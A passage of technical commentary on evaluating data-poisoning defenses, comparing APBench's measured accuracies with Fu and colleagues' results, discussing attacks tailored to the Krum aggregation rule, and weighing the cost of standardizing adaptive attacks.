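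APBench's test with larger perturbations, a poison radius of 16 and a trainer's radius of 8, should have favored the attacker more. Fu and colleagues had reduced accuracy to 36.4% at those radii, but APBench measured 75.6%. The likely reason is that the noise was still generated for a trainer's radius of 4, the only value APBench lists. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 75.1% when the noise was generated for half the trainer's actual radius.

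The federated-learning benchmark also includes attacks tailored to particular defenses. One adjusts a malicious update until Krum, a rule that selects an update close to many others, would choose it. An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule assumes one at random. An attack tailored to Krum is a strong test of Krum but not necessarily of the other defenses.

A benchmark could instead standardize how attacks adapt, for example by requiring the attacker to retrain the surrogate with each defense and craft new poison. For APBench's nine attacks and eight defenses, this would require up to 72 crafting runs per dataset, and Fu and colleagues' noise alone takes 22.6 hours to craft for CIFAR-10. This procedure would also leave out the three attacks without a surrogate, for which someone would have to devise a new pattern by hand.
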